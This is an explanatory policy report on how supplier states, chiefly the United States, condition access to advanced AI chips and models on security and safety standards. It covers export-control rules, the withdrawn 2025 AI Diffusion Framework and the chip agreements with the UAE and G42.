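# Conditioning access to advanced chips and AI models on security and safety standards

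## How a state can trade chips and models for conditions

Conditional access means supplying advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips or AI models only to recipients that agree to and meet stated conditions. The supplier state is the state whose law governs the export. This is currently mostly the United States, because US companies design most of the best chips and train the strongest models. A recipient state is one whose government or companies want the chips or models. In return for access, the supplier state may ask a data center owner to guard against theft, refuse certain customers, develop AI in a certain way, or pay.

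The practice grew out of US limits on exports of advanced AI chips to China, which began in October 2022. The US government soon had to decide what to require of buyers in other countries, since they could resell or rent the chips to Chinese companies. Two US efforts have shaped the subject most. One is the AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025, a worldwide scheme that the Trump administration never enforced and formally withdrew in November 2026. The other is a series of chip agreements with the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and its AI company G42 from 2024 to 2026.

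Most of the conditions so far are security standards, which protect chips and models against theft, forbidden users and diversion (the transfer of chips to a user or place that the supplier state has not allowed). Safety standards govern how companies develop, test or deploy AI so that it does not cause serious harm. A recipient can fully meet security standards and ignore safety standards. For example, someone could still use a well-guarded data center to train a model that helps its users make biological weapons.

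### Why chips give the supplier leverage

An advanced AI chip is a processor powerful enough to fall under US export controls on AI computing. Developers train the most capable models, known as frontier models, on clusters of many thousands of these chips. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that the computing power used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. In mid-2026 the group estimated that the largest AI data center it knew of had the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s (a widely used chip from Nvidia, the leading designer) and a capital cost of $35 billion. A state that wants to train such models at home therefore needs so many chips that it is hard to buy them quietly, and it has to keep buying more.

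Computing power is easier to control than the other ingredients of AI. Ansari (2026) gives three reasons in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. Outsiders can detect large training runs, which need physical sites that draw a lot of electricity. A state can deny chips to a buyer. Regulators can count operations per second, which gives them a rough proxy for capability. A finished model has these properties to a lesser degree. It consists of weights, the learned numbers that make it work, and anyone with a copy can run it.

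Few companies can make advanced chips. Each chip combines logic, which does the calculations, with high-bandwidth memory, which feeds it data, and advanced packaging joins the two. Epoch AI puts the Taiwanese company TSMC's share of the world's most advanced chip fabrication at about 90%. It also estimates that four US designers, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, used more than 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory by value in 2025. Lin points out in *Beyond TSMC and EUV* that leading-edge fabrication also depends on machinery over which a single Dutch company has a monopoly.

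For now, scarcity also helps the supplier. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) reports that the three makers of high-bandwidth memory were effectively sold out in May 2026 and that the shortage would likely last through 2027. During the shortage, a US company barred from selling to one buyer can sell the same chip to the next in the queue, so the blocked sale costs it little. It would cost more in a glut.

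US companies also own much of the existing stock of chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that five of them owned over 70% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, while Chinese companies owned just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips and capacity that Chinese firms rent abroad. A recipient that fails to get chips from the United States will find few other large pools of computing power to rent. Chinese suppliers are the main alternative, but they work at a smaller scale. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier, 2026) estimates that the site, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest data center.

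### How US export rules work

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls. A company that wants to send a controlled item to a restricted destination or user applies to BIS for an export license, which permits a given export and can carry conditions. The rules also set how officials review an application: with a presumption of approval, with a presumption of denial, or case by case. In January 2026, BIS moved exports to China of Nvidia's H200, equivalent chips and weaker chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review with strict conditions (Morgan Lewis, *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China*, 2026).

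BIS decides which chips to control using total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of trillions of operations a chip can perform each second multiplied by the length, in bits, of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is roughly 15,800. Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) explains that the main control covers any data center chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and also chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density (TPP divided by chip area) of at least 5.92. Without the density clause, a designer could avoid the control by splitting one powerful chip into several small ones. TPP adds up across chips, so BIS can also use it to measure whole data centers.

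The chip's destination matters as much. The rules sort countries into groups that determine how favorably each is treated. Group D:5 holds the countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Groups D:1 and D:4 hold others that raise security or missile concerns, and A:5 holds close partners. Exporting advanced chips to any of these D groups requires a license. Since November 19, 2026, so does exporting them to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes an exemption for US-owned buyers in those five countries if the exporter reports the sale. A supplier state can also offer a country a move to a better group. In July 2026 BIS moved the UAE from D:4 to A:5 but, as the law firm Covington explains, kept a license requirement for advanced chips going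 to any buyer there that it had not approved by name.

The license requirement depends on the buyer's ownership as well as the chips' destination. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country needs a license to get the chips anywhere in the world.

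Some controlled shipments do not require a license application. Under a license exception, an exporter that meets the terms may ship without applying. BIS can also approve a data center operator in advance as a validated end user, so its suppliers do not need a license for each delivery. Both arrangements suit conditional access because a recipient does the work of meeting the conditions once and then receives chips with less delay.

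The foreign direct product rule extends US export controls to chips made abroad. This matters because TSMC makes most of the chips in Taiwan, and a distributor may ship them straight to a customer elsewhere in Asia. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, US export rules cover a foreign-made advanced chip if it is the direct product of listed US technology or software, or if it comes from a plant where some essential equipment, even testing equipment, is such a product. Most advanced chips made anywhere depend on at least some American software or tools, and since January 2025 the rule has applied to shipments to every country. Not every shipment needs a license, though. A sale to a German company in Germany, for example, is covered by the rules but can go ahead without one. Enforcement is also limited. According to Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork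 for Global and Metered Access* (2025), the bureau's use of such rules has arguably far outpaced its ability to enforce them abroad.

A user need not own a chip to benefit from it. Remote access means using chips in a data center in another country over a network, and until recently it offered Chinese companies a way around the limits on shipment. The November 2026 rule requires a license for chips that will go to a data center serving companies from D:5 countries or Macau with more than 12,000,000 TPP in total, the equivalent of about 760 H100s. BIS described the aim, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), as bringing protections on remote access into line with those on physical shipment. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's official term for AI.)

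### Four kinds of condition

Security standards are the most familiar kind of condition. The January 2026 Federal Register rule on H200 sales to China requires exporters to certify that the recipient has shown sufficient security procedures. The earlier AI Diffusion Framework would have gone much further, requiring data center operators in most countries to meet detailed criteria on physical security, staff vetting and the supply chain before they could become validated end users.

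Limits on users and uses set who may benefit from a chip once it is in place, and for what purpose. For example, ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* explains that the exporter must confirm that the chips will not go to forbidden military, intelligence or weapons uses. The exporter must also describe to BIS how the recipient checks its customers' identity, and name intended remote users from certain countries. These limits and security standards both guard against diversion, but they require different evidence. An inspector can check a fence by looking at it, while establishing who really owns a customer may take weeks of paperwork.

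Supplier states have rarely made access to chips conditional on safety standards. They could, for example, require a recipient to test each powerful model for dangerous abilities before release and to report serious incidents. Rules of this type exist in domestic law. Ansari notes that the European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most heavily trained general-purpose models to assess and reduce risk and to report incidents. The AI Diffusion Framework promised access to those willing to accept "safety and security mitigations", in the words of Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, but the criteria that Gibson Dunn lists for data centers cover ownership, protection and acceptable use, and none requires testing the models that a recipient trains.

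Payments include pledges by the recipient to invest in the supplier's economy. Tariffs are similar, and the H200 decision arrived alongside higher US tariffs on chips of the same performance. A payment does nothing by itself to protect a chip or make a model safer, and it reduces the recipient's willingness to accept other conditions.

Some terms fit more than one of these kinds. BIS allows G42 to receive advanced chips without a license only until April 6, 2027, unless it becomes a US company before then, a condition that concerns control as much as money. Other terms apply to the exporter and benefit US buyers, such as the requirement that a seller's H200 sales to China amount to no more than half the computing power it ships to US customers.

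### Two tests of a bargain

Whether such a bargain works depends on whether the recipient accepts the conditions and later keeps them, and simple arithmetic can model both decisions.

The acceptance test compares the deal with what the recipient could get elsewhere. Call the value of access *V*, the cost of meeting the conditions *C*, and the value of the best alternative *A*. The recipient accepts if

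*V* − *C* ≥ *A*.

Suppose access to US chips is worth 100 to a recipient state, and its best alternative, perhaps Chinese chips, is worth 60. The supplier's conditions can then reduce the value of the deal by at most 40 before the state prefers the alternative. If the alternative improves to 90, that limit falls to 10, even though the US chips have not changed. The limit covers all the supplier's demands together, so if an investment pledge takes up 25 of the original 40, only 15 is left for security and safety conditions.

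The compliance test applies once the recipient has the chips. Let *G* be the gain from breaking the terms, *p* the chance that the supplier detects the breach, and *L* the loss that follows detection. The recipient complies if

*G* ≤ *p* × *L*.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a recipient would gain 12 by letting a forbidden customer use the chips, that the supplier would detect this 30% of the time, and that the recipient would lose 30 if caught. The expected loss is 0.3 × 30 = 9, so breaking the terms leaves the recipient 3 better off on average. To remove that advantage, the supplier must raise the detection rate to 40%, raise the loss to 40, or reduce the gain from serving the forbidden customer.

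The two tests are connected because the main thing a recipient can lose is the deal itself. If access is worth 100 to the recipient, its best alternative is worth 60 and the burden of the conditions is 10, it is 30 better off inside the deal and would lose that 30 in a complete cutoff. If the alternative rises to 90, the recipient is no better off inside the deal than outside. It might still accept, but the threat of a cutoff would no longer deter violations. A better alternative therefore weakens the supplier's leverage both when the deal is signed and afterwards.

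Stricter terms can deter a breach or encourage one. If inspections add 5 to the cost of the conditions but raise the chance of detection from 30% to 60%, the margin shrinks to 25 and the expected loss rises to 0.6 × 25 = 15, which outweighs a gain of 12. An equally costly condition that didn't improve detection would make a breach more attractive, because it would only shrink the margin.

The supplier can add other penalties to the cutoff. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) lists several for countries that tolerate evasion: import restrictions, new license requirements for chips and a downgrade in their export status. Penalizing the country gives its government a reason to police its own companies, since a data center company may keep the whole gain from a forbidden customer while the country bears most of the loss. The tests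 leave out this difference because they treat the company and the government as a single party. They also assume that the supplier will impose the loss, which it may hesitate to do when its own companies would lose sales.

### What the supplier can still withdraw

The possible size of the loss *L* depends on what the recipient already holds. Chips in the recipient's own data center keep working whatever the supplier thinks of the recipient. US law covers later changes of use, so an operator that starts serving a forbidden customer may need a license, but the export controls themselves provide no way to verify what chips do after a sale. Ansari reviews on-chip devices that might meter or halt a chip's work and judges that metering still needs research. The paper cites estimates of 18 months to four years for development, then four more years for wide deployment.

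BIS has tended to restrict future shipments rather than the use of chips already delivered. When it confirmed in May 2026 that overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies needed licenses, it also told bona fide data center operators that they could keep using the chips they had until further notice. Its November rule gives data centers that already serve such companies on a large scale 90 days to obtain a license, "or face future export restrictions".

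Most of the leverage in a chip deal thus comes from future deliveries, and a supplier that sends everything at once gives it up. Suppose that of the 30 the recipient stands to lose, 24 comes from chips still on order and 6 from repairs and support. After the last shipment only the 6 remains, and with a 30% chance of detection, the recipient can expect to gain from any breach worth more than 1.8 to it. Delivering in stages keeps more at risk for longer. Rapid growth in data centers also helps the supplier, because a delivered cluster soon falls behind. Epoch AI finds that the record for the largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, so a site that matched the record on opening would have about 30% of it a year later. A recipient content with older chips, for instance to run existing models for its hospitals, would feel this pressure much less.

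A supplier has far more control over a hosted model. The developer keeps the weights on its own servers and answers customers' requests over a network, so it can see misuse in the traffic and close an account at once. A developer that hands over the weights loses this control. According to Gibson Dunn, BIS worried when drafting the AI Diffusion Framework that copied weights can go anywhere in the world instantly, and there is no next shipment to hold back if the recipient already has the version it wants.

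A government that fears a sudden cutoff will value a hosted model less than an equally capable one that runs on its own soil, which lowers *V* in the acceptance test. It will therefore accept the fewest conditions for the form of access that is easiest to withdraw.

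## The 2025 US AI Diffusion Framework and its withdrawal

The AI Diffusion Framework offered almost every country conditional access to advanced chips on one published set of terms. BIS issued it on January 13, 2025, a week before the Biden administration left office, as an interim final rule, which takes effect before the agency considers public comments. Exporters had until May 15 to comply, but on May 13 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The framework is therefore useful mainly as a design that sets out in detail what the United States was prepared to ask of other countries and give them in return.

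Earlier US controls aimed to keep even small numbers of chips out of China and a few other states. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) dealt with large numbers of chips going everywhere else. BIS reasoned that exporting the most advanced models, or enough chips to train them, raises the risk of theft or diversion even when the buyer is a vetted company in an allied country. It also accepted that foreign companies need chips for the benefits of AI to spread, and that US developers may need data centers abroad to stay ahead. BIS therefore required a license for advanced chips going to any destination, but waived or eased that requirement for buyers that accepted conditions.

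### Three tiers of countries

The terms depended first on the buyer's location. Law firms such as Perkins Coie sorted the destinations into three tiers, and that label became common.

The top tier consisted of the United States and 18 allies. Twelve were in Europe (the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway, Sweden and Finland), and the other six were Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. BIS said it chose them because their governments had taken steps to prevent diversion and their companies were likely to use advanced models in ways that served the common interests of the United States and its partners. Buyers there needed no license if they signed a one-time certificate promising not to pass the chips to companies from outside the group or rent such companies enough computing power to train a frontier model.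 The certificate had to go to BIS only when a buyer's chips reached 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s.

This waiver covered a company only if its ultimate parent was also headquartered in a top-tier country. A Polish company's data center in Germany would still have needed a license, although BIS would have applied a presumption of approval.

The bottom tier consisted of Macau and the 22 states in country group D:5, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The framework kept the existing strict rules for them, under which BIS presumptively denied any license application.

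Every other country fell into the middle tier, including India, Israel, Switzerland, Brazil, Saudi Arabia and the UAE. Ten European Union member states were in the top tier and 17 in the middle one. The change was large for many middle-tier countries. For example, a Polish company could previously import any number of advanced chips without a license, provided it had no parent company from China or another D:5 country, but the framework set a national limit for Poland.

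### Small orders and country caps

A license exception let each middle-tier buyer receive up to 26.9 million TPP in a calendar year, about 1,700 H100s, without a license. BIS wanted universities, hospitals and ordinary businesses to be able to keep buying, but set the limit well below what a developer needs to train a leading model.

Several details made the exception harder to abuse. The limit applied to the ultimate parent company, so a corporate group could not get around it by ordering through each subsidiary. The exporter had to ship directly to the buyer, not through a distributor. It also had to obtain the buyer's written statement that the order would not take it over the limit and send this to BIS within 30 days of shipment. Any shipment of 3.2 million TPP, about 200 chips, required advance notice. BIS still relied on the buyer's own word about who its parent was and what it had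 already received.

Another exception covered chips that a private company needed for developing, producing or storing hardware. An assembly plant in a middle-tier country could therefore receive chips, build them into servers and ship the servers on. The plant had to account for every chip it received and shipped, and it could not use the chips to train a model.

Larger purchases required a license. BIS would presume approval until the chips licensed for a country reached 790 million TPP, then deny further applications. This cap covered 2025 through 2027, so a country that filled it in the first year would have had to wait for the next allocation. Chips delivered before 2025 did not count, and neither did chips that had since broken down or left the country. Exporters had to attach a purchase order to each application, which kept them from reserving part of a country's cap for sales they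 had not made. BIS planned to publish a running total for each country.

### Validated end users

BIS deliberately set tight caps, writing that they would encourage buyers to become validated end users, who accepted security conditions in return for far more chips. It had opened this status to data centers in October 2024, and the framework split it into universal and national routes. The owner of the chips had to apply, and any other company running them needed the status too.

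The universal route was for companies headquartered in the top tier. One approval let such a company build data centers anywhere outside the embargoed states, and BIS was to decide on complete applications within 30 days. The company had to give 180 days' notice before sending chips to a new site.

In exchange, the company could place no more than 25% of its total computing power outside the top tier, and no more than 7% in any single country there. A US company also had to keep at least half in the United States. A US cloud company with the equivalent of one million H100s would have had to keep at least 500,000 in the United States. It could have placed up to 250,000 in middle-tier countries, with at most 70,000 in each, so reaching the limit in three countries would have left 40,000 for all the others. Because the limits were percentages, a company already at the 7% limit in a country could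 add seven chips there only if its total grew by 100.

The national route was open to companies from any country outside the bottom tier, but each approval covered only one country. Several US agencies reviewed applicants, who had to submit a list of current and potential customers. Applicants also had to show they could verify that the chips had not left the country, for example by measuring how long signals took to travel between the chips and nearby secure servers.

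A national validated end user received its own allocation, which rose each quarter from 633 million TPP at the start of 2025 to 5,064 million in 2027. BIS set these figures about 12 months behind its forecast of the clusters that developers would need to train the most advanced models. Later data suggest that the forecast was reasonable. The allocation for mid-2026 was between 170,000 and 220,000 H100s, roughly a quarter to a third of the size of the largest AI data center that Epoch AI knew of at the time. The largest data center from a year earlier would have been close to the same fraction of that size.

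According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, chips that went to validated end users of either type did not count against the host country's cap. Several national validated end users could operate in the same country, each with its own full allocation.

### What governments had to sign

A middle-tier government could raise its country's cap by up to 100% by giving the United States certain assurances. The framework describes these only as a commitment to protect advanced chips in a way consistent with US national security interests. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that signatories would align their export control, clean energy and technology security efforts with those of the United States. BIS published no model agreement and no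 list of laws a government would have to pass. The list of countries that had given assurances was empty when the rule was published.

The US government could open talks itself, or a company applying to exceed its country's cap could prompt them by naming officials in its own government for BIS to contact. This gave local data center companies a reason to lobby their governments for an agreement with Washington.

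The agreement affected companies' status as well as the cap. Under the conditions for validated end users, a company could obtain national status only if its government had an arrangement with the United States, although another passage of the rule states merely that the United States "may" seek assurances first. If either government ended the arrangement, BIS could revoke the status of the companies that depended on it.

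### An example: Poland

Poland's cap for 2025 to 2027 was 790 million TPP (total processing performance). One H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the cap equaled 50,000 H100s, the figure the White House gave. Because the cap limited computing power, Poland could have bought only 25,000 of a chip twice as powerful. The 50,000 H100s, bought over three years, would have amounted to about 7% of the largest AI data center of mid-2026.

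The other routes would have added chips as follows.

| Source of chips | TPP | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Country cap, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| Country cap after a government arrangement | 1,580 million | 100,000 |
| One national validated end user, end of 2025 | 1,582.5 million | 100,000 |
| One national validated end user, end of 2026 | 4,272.75 million | 270,000 |
| One national validated end user, 2027 | 5,064 million | 320,000 |
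| One universal validated end user that owns a million H100s, at the 7% limit | 1,106 million | 70,000 |

With a government arrangement and one national validated end user, Poland could have had 420,000 H100s by 2027, more than eight times its basic cap. A large US cloud company could have brought in 70,000 more.

Most of this gain would have come from the validated companies, since a single national validated end user could have added 320,000 chips, while doubling the cap would have added only 50,000. If BIS had required a government arrangement before approving any national validated end user, Poland could have gained 370,000 chips by signing one.

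The framework also changed the test for whether a buyer would accept the security conditions. A buyer in Poland that rejected them could still share in the country's 50,000 chips and place small orders, in addition to whatever it could get from other suppliers, so the conditions had to be worth accepting for the additional chips alone.

### The conditions for a validated end user

The Bureau of Industry and Security set out 19 numbered paragraphs for validated end users in supplement no. 10 to part 748 of the export regulations. Most were due to apply from May 15, 2025. They required an operator to:

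- have a credible plan for, or a record of, securing large data centers, obeying US export law and respecting human rights;
- have no ties, including joint research, to the foreign military and military intelligence bodies that US export rules restrict;
- remove advanced chips and networking equipment made by companies from embargoed states from its supply chain, and follow US rules on investing in those states;
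- report joint ventures with such companies, and the stakes that they held in the operator, apart from very small ones;
- show that no embargoed state could influence it through ownership or control, under criteria adapted from the rules for US defense contractors;
- keep chips away from embargoed states, parties under US sanctions and people working for them;
- prevent customers from using the chips for forbidden military purposes, censorship or unlawful surveillance;
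- track chips in transit, report any theft or tampering within 30 days, and dispose of old chips in a way that others could verify;
- account for all its chips twice a year, keep records for five years and cooperate with BIS audits.

The operator also had to obtain permission before training a frontier model in a middle-tier country, or before renting computing power to a company from such a country to train one. The threshold was 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, the same one BIS used for its new control on the weights of closed models. The limit did not apply to running existing models or selling access to them over a network.

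BIS gave operators until January 15, 2026, to meet the three most demanding security paragraphs. The first covered buildings and computer systems. Data centers had to meet FedRAMP High, the US government's standard for cloud services that hold its most sensitive unclassified data, and an accredited outside assessor had to confirm this every year. Operators needed plans to prevent the seizure of chips, and hardware and software to detect tampering. Server areas could not have windows, and they needed either guards patrolling at all hours or an intrusion alarm that brought a response within 15 minutes.

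The second of these paragraphs dealt with attacks on AI systems. The operator had to log how customers used them and store the weights of frontier models on devices that no other organization shared. It also had to limit how much data each interface could send out. Any interface fast enough to send out all the weights within six months had to be narrow and well defined, such as one that only returns a model's answers. For a model with one terabyte of weights, the threshold would be about 63 kilobytes per second, far slower than a typical home internet connection.

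The last paragraph with the later deadline required operators to vet everyone with unescorted access to the data center and to exclude anyone who was on a US sanctions list or had worked for the government, army or intelligence services of an embargoed state. Former employees of companies from those states could work at the data center after additional checks. Operators also needed a program to detect insider threats.

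An operator that broke the terms could lose its status in one country or worldwide, and BIS could refuse it further chips and licenses. For the compliance test, this means the loss after detection could extend well beyond the site of the breach.

Nearly all of these are security standards. The human rights clauses concern what customers do with the chips. Since the supplement required no safety tests and exempted the intentional publication of model weights, an operator could have trained a model below the threshold and published its weights without breaching any condition. The framework's contribution to safety was indirect. BIS expected that slowing the spread of the largest clusters and the most advanced weights would leave time to understand each new generation of models and develop protections before those models became common worldwide.

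### The withdrawal

In January 2025, BIS made the framework's license exceptions and validated end user routes available so that companies could act early. The government also added codes for both routes to its export filing system, according to the notice *New BIS License Types C76*. The administration stopped the framework's obligations two days before they were due to take effect.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave its reasons on May 13 in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025). It argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with new regulation, and harmed relations with dozens of countries "by downgrading them to second-tier status". The head of BIS, Jeffery Kessler, told enforcement officials not to apply the rule and promised a strategy that would share US technology with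 trusted countries while keeping it from adversaries. On the same day, BIS issued guidance on Chinese chips, the use of US chips to train Chinese models, and diversion.

The announcement did not repeal the rule. A US agency normally repeals a regulation by issuing another one, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had only said that it planned to repeal the rule and write a replacement. In July 2026, BIS still listed the repeal as a planned rulemaking. The conditions for validated end users were still in the Code of Federal Regulations on August 26, according to CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces trade regulations.

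In May 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, considered whether the Congressional Review Act covered BIS's announcement. The Act requires an agency to send a new rule to both houses of Congress and the head of the GAO before it can take effect, which gives Congress a chance to reject it. BIS had not submitted the announcement. The Commerce Department argued that the announcement only opened a rulemaking process and told the public how it would use its enforcement discretion. GAO accepted this argument for the planned repeal, on which the department had taken none of the necessary steps (*U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security*, 2026). It rejected the argument for the decision not to enforce the framework, because that decision was definite, applied to everyone and suspended duties the framework had created. The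 decision was therefore itself a rule under the Act. The framework was still legally in effect in the meantime.

So an exporter who shipped 5,000 H100s to a Polish company without a license in June 2026 was doing what BIS had said it could, but the text of the regulations prohibited it. Senator Elizabeth Warren had the GAO's decision printed in the Congressional Record. Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026) point out in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* that the decision probably had little practical effect, because the GAO cannot force BIS to enforce anything.

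### The guidance of May 31, 2026

The decision not to enforce the rule also created doubt about an older control. Since November 2023, BIS had required licenses for exports to foreign subsidiaries of companies from China and other D:5 countries. For the most powerful chips, the framework folded this requirement into a new worldwide license requirement. Once BIS stopped enforcing the worldwide requirement, exporters could reasonably wonder whether the older restriction had lapsed too.

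The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) answered on May 31, 2026, more than a year later. It said that the restriction on Chinese-owned buyers predated the framework and remained in force, and that its policy of not enforcing the worldwide requirement applied only to chips for other buyers. BIS was thus enforcing one part of a paragraph of the 2025 rule but not the rest. In June, its *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) confirmed that servers and other products containing the chips were also covered.

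By this account, the restriction had applied all along. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* instead describes an opening that the Commerce Department created in May 2025, and says it is unclear how many chips passed through it. The two accounts differ on what the law was, and exporters had reason to be unsure during that year. Carrying over the existing restriction in a separate paragraph would have avoided the problem.

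Rosenbaum and Levitt found that BIS had not issued a replacement by June 5, 2026. BIS formally withdrew the framework in November. The controls on five high-risk countries and on remote access that took effect on November 19 are the closest thing to the promised replacement, but they are much narrower. A Polish company with no customers from embargoed states is in the same position as before 2025.

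### Evidence on compliance

The framework provides almost no evidence on whether recipients would have followed its conditions. BIS withdrew the rule before the January 2026 deadline for meeting its three hardest security paragraphs, and never had to decide whether to revoke anyone's status. The gain from a breach, the chance of detection and the supplier's willingness to punish were never tested. BIS cited regulatory burden and diplomacy as its reasons for the withdrawal, not any failure by recipients to meet the terms.

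Evidence on acceptance is nearly as limited. The offer stood for four months, and the administration that made it left office after the first week. Few governments could have negotiated an arrangement so quickly, and many may have expected the terms to change. A low number of signatures or applications in that period would therefore not prove that recipients found the conditions too demanding.

The episode shows how doubts about whether a supplier will keep its rule affect a recipient's decision to comply, since meeting the conditions costs money before any additional chips arrive. To use invented figures, if preparing a data center costs its owner 10 and validated status would bring it chips worth 30, preparing is worthwhile only if the rule has at least a one-in-three chance of surviving. If the supplier drops the rule, the owner can buy the same chips without the status and has wasted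 the 10. An owner who began hiring assessors and rebuilding server rooms in early 2025 lost that money in May, when the US withdrew the rule, while one who had waited lost nothing and could order as many chips as it could pay for.

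## The chip agreements with the UAE and G42, 2024 to 2026

The AI Diffusion Framework would have given the UAE the same published terms as Poland or Brazil. But the UAE negotiated its own terms, starting before the framework existed and continuing after the Trump administration dropped it. Its leading AI company gave up Chinese equipment, and its government promised large investments in the United States. In return, the UAE at first received chips in licensed batches, with many of the chips going to US companies' data centers. In July 2026, its government and a short list of companies gained license-free access.

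The UAE's leading AI company is G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is also the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. G42's subsidiary Core42 provides cloud computing, and MGX is a separate state-backed investment firm. The UAE belonged to country group D:4 until July 2026, so exporters needed a license to send advanced chips to buyers there.

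### Microsoft's investment and the break with Huawei

G42's investments and dealings in China had drawn growing scrutiny from US lawmakers. According to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025), the company cut its business ties with Chinese firms in November 2023. As background to the break, SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft invests $1.5B in UAE-based AI company G42* (2024) cites a Bloomberg report that G42 had reached an understanding with the US Commerce Department in 2023 to scale back its presence in China. It also cites a Financial Times report that G42 had agreed to remove hardware made by the Chinese telecoms and chip company Huawei from its AI infrastructure.

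The removal of Huawei hardware was part of a deal with Microsoft. Microsoft (2024) announced in April 2024 that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42 for a minority stake and that its president, Brad Smith, would join G42's board. G42 agreed to move its data platform and other essential systems to Microsoft's cloud. A White House official later called the investment "generally a positive development" because it had forced G42 to break with Huawei (Fast Company Middle East, *White House praises $1.5 billion Microsoft-G42 deal for cutting Huawei ties*).

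The conditions were set out in an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, which, despite its name, is between the two companies. They drafted it in close consultation with both governments. Microsoft (2025) says it also consulted Republicans and Democrats in Congress and changed the text to reflect their suggestions. The agreement commits both companies to meet or exceed US standards on cybersecurity, physical security, export controls, data protection, checks on customers' identity and "responsible AI". The "responsible AI" commitment is the closest the UAE agreements come to a safety standard, but Microsoft does not explain in its summary what it requires.

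In return, the UAE gained chips on its soil, though Microsoft held many of them. Under licenses from the Biden administration, Microsoft built up the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100s in the country, or roughly 7,000 H100s by total processing performance. Microsoft attributes the licenses in large part to its work on meeting their cybersecurity and national security conditions. Semafor reports that G42 also obtained licenses in this period.

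### The partnership of May 2025

During President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi in May 2025, days after BIS had announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Framework, the two governments agreed on a "US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership". Under the terms in the US Commerce Department's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation*, the United States would help launch a one-gigawatt data center, the first part of a planned five-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi. The UAE would invest in digital infrastructure in the United States, and the two governments would make it easier for Emirati funds to invest there. The Abu Dhabi cluster would have to meet "robust US security standards", which the text does not define. A working group was to start monitoring progress within 30 days.

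The published text does not give a number of chips. The figure of up to 500,000 of Nvidia's latest chips a year comes from press reports, and TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* (2026) repeats it. In Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026), Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy estimate that 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips fill a 100-megawatt data center. At that rate, a year's deliveries of 500,000 chips would fill about 1.4 gigawatts, and filling the whole five-gigawatt cluster would take about three and a half years. G42 had sought about 100,000 chips a year, a fifth of the reported total.

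The text also gave no figure for the investments. The UAE has pledged $1.4 trillion of investment in the United States, and in July 2026 its foreign trade minister said it was ahead of schedule.

Two weeks after the visit, the UAE's ambassador in Washington gave more detail on security in *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership* (Al Otaiba, 2025). He explained that Emirati organizations that bought controlled US technology would work inside a "Regulated Technology Environment" with regular audits, outside validation and oversight by both governments. He compared the arrangement to the UAE's civilian nuclear program, which operates under strict safeguards. G42 would build the Abu Dhabi campus with the US companies OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia and Cisco and Japan's SoftBank, starting with 200 megawatts in 2026.

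Under the partnership, each sale still required a license from the US government. BIS had stopped enforcing the Diffusion Framework, but the older rule for D:4 countries still applied to the UAE.

### Licenses for US companies, then for G42

US companies received the first licenses. In September 2025 the Commerce Department let Microsoft send newer GB300 chips to the UAE, equivalent to an additional 60,400 A100s, or roughly 19,000 H100s. Microsoft described the conditions only as "updated and stringent technology safeguards".

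In October, the US government approved billions of dollars' worth of chips for the UAE, but only for US companies such as Oracle, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Semafor. The approval followed an Emirati agreement to make reciprocal investments of an undisclosed amount in the United States. The UAE had in effect exchanged investment for chips that US companies would own. It gained computing power within its borders and customers for its electricity, but G42 could not decide who used the chips.

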